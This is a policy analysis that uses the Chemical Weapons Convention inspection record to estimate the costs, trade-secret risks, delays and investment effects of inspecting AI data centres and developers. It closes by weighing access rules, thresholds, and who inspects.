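Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have cost companies little, and there is no confirmed case of a trade secret leaking through one. Whether AI inspections would go as well depends mostly on what the inspectors examine. Counting chips in a data centre is a lot like checking a chemical plant, so the chemical record is a better guide to that than to reading a developer's training code or interviewing its researchers.

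### What one visit would cost a company

No company has published its costs for hosting AI inspectors, so any estimate has to start from assumptions about staff, pay and idle chips.

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how an inspection visit might go. The company would first send the inspectors its export licence, chip inventory and a map of the server racks. On site, the inspectors would compare the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips with the inventory and photograph the equipment.

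Suppose four employees each spend five days preparing, five accompany the inspectors for three days, and one spends five days on follow-up. That makes 40 working days, or $40,000 if each day costs the company $1,000. The inspectors open 300 of the site's 1,250 servers, which hold eight chips each, and staff switch each server off for four hours. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the lost rent is:

300 servers × 8 chips × 4 hours × $3 = $28,800

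The visit therefore costs $68,800. Reading labels without opening the servers would cost less, but labels can be faked. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers. If a provider replaced 13 of the 1,250 servers with replicas, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have about a 3% chance of missing every replica.

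Suppose an inspection visit takes ten working days from each of twelve people at an AI developer: eight researchers and managers, and four lawyers and security staff. At $4,000 per person per day, or about $1 million a year, their time costs $480,000. If the developer also has to pause a training run on 100,000 chips, it loses $7.2 million a day at the same rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

The table varies these assumptions. Its figures are based on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue and a data centre that rents out every chip all year for a total of about $263 million.

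| Visit | Company staff | Idle chips | Total cost | Share of yearly revenue | Multiple of chemical average ($12,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, labels only | 15 days at $800 | None | $12,000 | 0.005% | 1 |
| Data centre, servers opened | 40 days at $1,000 | 2,400 for 4 hours | $68,800 | 0.03% | 6 |
| Data centre, whole site stopped | 100 days at $1,500 | 10,000 for a day | $870,000 | 0.3% | 73 |
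| Developer, short visit | 30 days at $2,000 | None | $60,000 | 0.0006% | 5 |
| Developer, full visit | 120 days at $4,000 | None | $480,000 | 0.005% | 40 |
| Developer, run paused for a day | 120 days at $4,000 | 100,000 for a day | $7.7 million | 0.08% | 640 |
| Developer, run paused for two weeks | 120 days at $4,000 | 100,000 for 14 days | $101 million | 1% | 8,400 |

Most of these visits cost more than a chemical inspection but take a smaller share of revenue. A chemical plant that sells 200 tonnes a year at $5 a kilogram earns $1 million, so a $12,000 inspection costs it 1.2% of annual sales. Even the visit that stops the whole data centre for a day costs the provider about 0.3%.

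AI inspections would probably be much more frequent, though. Opening 300 servers every month would cost the data centre about $826,000 a year, or 0.3% of its revenue. A developer might also have inspectors permanently in its offices. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that all American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. Having two employees work full-time with the inspectors would cost a developer about $2 million a year, which is 0.02% of the large developer's revenue but 40% of the funds of a start-up that has raised $5 million.

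The cost of pausing a run is the least certain figure. It could be too high, because a developer can restart from a saved snapshot and might use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, or too low, because it leaves out the cost of launching the product late. If a new model would add $2 billion a year in sales, a two-week delay would cost about $77 million more.

The record of chemical plant inspections is a good guide to the cost of counting chips, and a fair guide to the cost of a developer's staff time once we adjust for pay and the frequency of inspections. We can't use it to estimate the cost of pausing a training run, which could be far larger than all the other costs combined.

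### Why a leak could hurt an AI developer more

A company that steals the recipe for a specialty chemical still needs a plant, people who can run it, and customers. Getting these can take years, which gives the victim time to notice and sue. A company that steals a model's weights can rent chips and use the model almost immediately, without paying to train it.

An inspector could memorize a training method, which makes it easier to take than model weights, which are large files. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes such secrets as "small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure", and a single one can be extremely valuable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. A method that good would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $14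 million. Few inspectors would ever see a method this valuable, but one who did could cause a large loss by revealing it.

A thief could also test a stolen idea with little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites research finding that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the most useful thing an inspector could remember and pass to a rival might be which ideas a developer had tried on a large scale and kept. A short list of those ideas could save the rival many failed large-scale experiments.

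AI secrets also lose their value faster than chemical ones. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. A secret method that cuts computation by two-thirds gives a developer roughly a year's lead, whereas a good chemical process can stay valuable for decades. A rule that barred former inspectors from working for a rival for two years would cover most of a training method's useful life.

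Even if each AI inspection were no more likely to leak than a chemical one, frequent visits would add up. If one leak in ten becomes known, the CWC record allows a leak rate of up to about 1 in 163 per inspection. For a chemical plant inspected once in thirty years, that is a tiny yearly risk. For an AI developer inspected every month, the limit would be about 7% a year:

1 − (1 − 1/163)¹² ≈ 0.07

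The chemical record cannot rule out a risk that most developers would find alarming, though the true risk could be much lower. It provides even less evidence about inspectors who work in the building every day.

Developers already guard this information from friendly governments. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the evidence it had redacted from METR's report on its research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the evidence even with the committee. A parliamentary committee isn't an inspectorate with secrecy rules, so the refusal does not show that Anthropic would resist every government inspector. But Anthropic is unlikely to show Chinese officials evidence that it withholds from British MPs.

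Data centres are a much easier case, because an inspector can count chips without seeing weights or code and may not even need to enter the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This would add little to normal maintenance. One research centre replaced about 0.45% of its AI chips each year because of faults, which would be 45 chips a year in a data centre with 10,000. The good record of chemical inspections on leaks is probably a fair guide to chip counts, and perhaps a pessimistic one, since an OPCW inspector sees the equipment that carries out a company's process.

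### When a compute provider holds someone else's secrets

In 1997 Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical told senators that makers of commodity chemicals could tolerate inspectors better than specialty makers like his company. Compute providers resemble commodity makers. They buy similar chips from the same few suppliers and compete on price, reliability and access to electricity. A rival that learned how many chips a provider owned would gain some advantage, but would still have to buy its own chips and find the power to run them. AI developers are more like Dixie, because their advantage comes from methods they worked out themselves.

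The comparison works less well when inspectors ask a provider for its records. Governments might want to know how much computation each customer has used. To check this, auditors would read the provider's billing records and its logs of which chips it assigned to whom. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates these audits "relatively invasive", and a simple example shows why. Suppose the records show that a developer rented 20,000 H100s for 60 days and used them at 40% of their top speed of 989 trillion calculations a second:

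20,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ calculations

A rival who saw this information would know roughly how large the developer's next model was and could guess when it would launch. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. The provider would bear little of the harm from a leak, so it might not argue hard for protection. The developer might not even know that inspectors had seen the information.

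Chemical inspectors see other companies' information too, since sales invoices name a plant's customers. The West German plant in the 1989 trial covered those names and still satisfied the inspectors. A compute provider could do something similar by giving each customer a code and reporting only whether its total computing use exceeded the limit. But a customer could split its work among several providers under different codes, so inspectors would need a way to link the codes. Whoever could link them would have access to confidential information from across the industry.

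Some companies do not fit either category. Google designs its own AI chips, runs data centres and trains models, so a chip count at one of its sites could bring inspectors close to all three kinds of secret. A developer that publishes its weights has much less to lose from a copied model after release, but may still want to protect its training methods. Governments would do better to base access rules on what is in a room than on the type of company that owns it.

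### Whether inspections would hold up AI development

Only one of the first seven American chemical companies to host inspectors stopped work during the visit. This record is a reasonable guide for a data centre, where staff can switch off a few servers at a time and move the work elsewhere. It is less reliable for a large training run, where thousands of chips work in step and losing some can stop the rest. Chips fail often enough that developers save snapshots of the run, so inspectors who gave some warning would not need to cause a long stoppage.

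Having to wait for permission is a bigger danger to innovation. OPCW inspectors cannot stop a plant from making its next batch, but the inspectors in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could stop a developer from starting a training run. The chemical record provides no evidence of how that power would affect innovation.

Delays do more harm in a fast-moving industry. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that scores on a broad measure of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. On that estimate, a developer that waits a month now gives up almost as much progress as it made in two months before October 2025. A developer three months ahead of a rival would lose about a sixth of its lead if it waited two weeks for an inspector while the rival kept working.

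Much of this harm would come from unequal delays. If every leading developer waited equally long, none would lose ground to the others, although their customers would get new models later. A deadline for inspectors would help, especially if a run could start automatically once the deadline passed. But an automatic start would weaken the rule, because a developer could overwhelm the inspectors with paperwork until the deadline passed.

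### Whether companies would invest less

Chemical companies had little reason to avoid products because of inspections, except perhaps at small Schedule 2 plants. Their main uncertainty was whether the treaty covered them, and governments could resolve this by publishing lists and thresholds.

AI thresholds would be harder to keep fixed than chemical ones. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ calculations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² in three years to restrain the same ability. Suppose inspectors supervise runs above 10²² calculations and lower that level at the same rate. A start-up whose largest run uses 10²¹ would come under supervision in just over two years, even if it never trained anything larger. An AI start-up would have more reason than Johnson to worry about changing limits, because the rule might not work unless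 its threshold fell.

Scher and colleagues want to avoid this by banning research that makes training more efficient. That might keep the threshold stable, but the ban would prevent far more innovation than the inspections. A milder agreement would need either a fixed schedule for lowering the threshold, so that investors could plan, or a narrower aim.

A moving threshold would be less of a risk to compute providers if inspectors only counted their chips, because each visit would cost so little. They might still lose investment if customers moved sensitive work to countries without inspections. That depends on whether providers there could get enough advanced chips.

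### Who would carry the burden

The OPCW had 5,072 inspectable facilities in 2024, so most went unvisited. There are only a few leading AI developers, and inspectors would probably visit all of them regularly. Reporting on them anonymously would also be difficult. The OPCW can publish the number of plants with problems without embarrassing anyone, but if an AI inspectorate said that one of five developers had broken a rule, journalists would soon work out which one.

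Data centres are more like chemical plants because there are many of them. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. That estimate is probably too low, and it includes many data centres that do not run AI. Visiting each one once a year would take roughly two to seven times as many inspections as the OPCW carries out in industry. Inspectors could instead choose some at random, as the OPCW does, which would reduce the burden on each.

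Small AI developers could avoid the burden that small chemical firms feared. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly because they recognise that checks could expose secrets and hinder innovation. Under such a rule, the richest companies would bear most of the cost, and a start-up below the threshold might gain a small advantage. Donald Rumsfeld argued nearly the opposite, that regulation protects large companies. Start-ups would lose this protection if the threshold fell faster than they could adapt.

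Competitors outside the agreement are a more serious concern for AI than they were for chemicals. Nearly every country has joined the CWC, and the treaty restricts trade with the few that have not. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its 2025 filing that even a suspension of US privileges under the treaty could effectively shut American companies out of the international chemical trade. An AI agreement might start with only two or three countries. A developer elsewhere would face no inspections or the delays they cause, and could attract researchers and investors from countries inside the agreement.

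Scher and colleagues would address this with export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls could be a stronger penalty than the CWC's trade rules because few companies make advanced chips, and a country cut off from them would struggle to catch up. But the Super Micro case suggests that smugglers will try to get around such controls. The penalty will also be a weaker deterrent if competitive models need fewer chips.

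### Why AI may be too different

Inspectors at a chemical plant know what they are looking for, so they can check for a listed nerve agent without learning how the company makes its paint additive. If an AI agreement restricted new training methods, the evidence of a violation would often be the trade secret itself. To decide whether a method was new, an inspector would have to understand it well enough to learn what a competitor would want to know. Drug companies had a similar problem with their microbe strains, and negotiators never solved it.

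The inspectors' governments would also have a stronger motive to steal secrets. Few governments cared about the recipe for an industrial solvent, but the United States and China both regard AI as important to their military and economic power. A state that placed a spy on an AI inspection team could gain more from one visit than from decades of chemical inspections. The OPCW's good record may be partly because its member states had little interest in what inspectors could see.

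There may also be less time to learn from mistakes with AI. OPCW inspectors and American officials took eighteen months to settle their disputes about access, and most of the plants' secrets were of modest value. In AI, a serious leak in the first year could give a leading developer's methods to its main rival. The agreement might not survive that, and improving the rules later would not make the methods secret again.

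These arguments are very strong against inspectors who read code, question researchers about their methods or approve each new technique, but much weaker against inspectors who count chips.

### Why careful access rules could work again

Governments can choose rules whose violations inspectors can detect without seeing secrets. At enrichment plants, inspectors look at pipes and uranium instead of opening the centrifuges. For AI, they could check chips, cables and power use, if the agreement limited the amount of computation rather than the methods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps checking only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. An inspector on such a visit would learn very little about a model.

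When inspectors do need to check code, software could read it for them and might report only that a run used a forbidden method, without showing the method to a person. This is promising, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that developers might trick the software, and that inspectors would have to make sure it had read the right code. Until researchers solve those problems, the prospect of software review is a reason to delay code inspection rather than assume it is safe.

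Developers also have to trust many people already. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced AI research. Some of them change employers and take ideas with them. A dozen inspectors who see parts of a project under escort would add little to the risk of leaks, provided they were no more likely to steal than an ordinary employee. That assumption is reasonable for evaluators such as METR but not for a rival government's officials.

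The OPCW and its members gave up on writing facility agreements for most chemical plants, but there are so few leading AI developers that an inspectorate could negotiate a detailed agreement with each. It could specify in each agreement which rooms inspectors may enter and which questions they may ask, and update these terms as methods change.

The case for careful rules is stronger for chip counts. If a rival state would get compulsory access to training methods, the case that AI is too different from chemical plants is more convincing, at least until software can do the checking reliably. Testing finished models falls in between, because inspectors can learn what a model does without learning how the developer made it.

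### The choices that would decide the outcome

The most important choice is what the agreement restricts, because inspectors can stay mostly in the data centre if it limits computation but must enter the developer's offices if it bans certain research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal, would adapt much of the OPCW's system to AI, including challenge inspections and usage logs linked to customers' identities. But the good record in chemical plants comes from routine inspections, and no state has ever used a challenge inspection.

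The threshold determines how many companies have to take part. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power only about 100 H100s. Lowering the threshold from 10 megawatts to 0.1 could therefore bring in many times more sites, most of them with fewer staff to handle a visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies labour as the main limit on physical inspections, so there would also be enough inspectors to visit only a small share of the companies.

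Governments must also decide who may see which information. An inspector from a neutral country, paid by an international body and barred from working for a developer for two years, would worry companies less than an official of a rival state. But the United States and China might not believe a neutral inspector's report about each other. As a compromise, rival officials could count chips together, while evaluators whom both sides accept do any work with models. The agreement would then need to specify which findings the evaluators could pass on, because sending every file to both governments would give a rival state the information companies want to protect.

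Companies would find delays easier to accept if inspectors had to answer by a fixed date and pay for chips they left idle without good reason. Pausing a large run costs $7.2 million a day, so an inspectorate that had to pay from its own budget would think carefully before asking for a pause. It might also hesitate when it had good reason to ask, so in serious cases the money should come from a separate fund.

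Trial inspections, starting in data centres, could show which of these arrangements work. They could copy Monsanto's experiment by adding an AI engineer to the inspection team and asking the engineer to learn as much as possible about the customers' models. If the engineer learned almost nothing from the chips but a lot from the billing records, governments would know to restrict access to the records.

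Inspections limited to large, declared data centres are gentler on companies, but they will miss secret sites, just as the IAEA's inspections of declared sites failed to reveal Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991. They will also miss much of the research that makes AI more efficient, because much of it needs only a few chips. A government that wanted to stop that research would need informants, intelligence agencies or inspectors inside laboratories. The evidence from chemical inspections gives companies the least reassurance about inspections inside laboratories.
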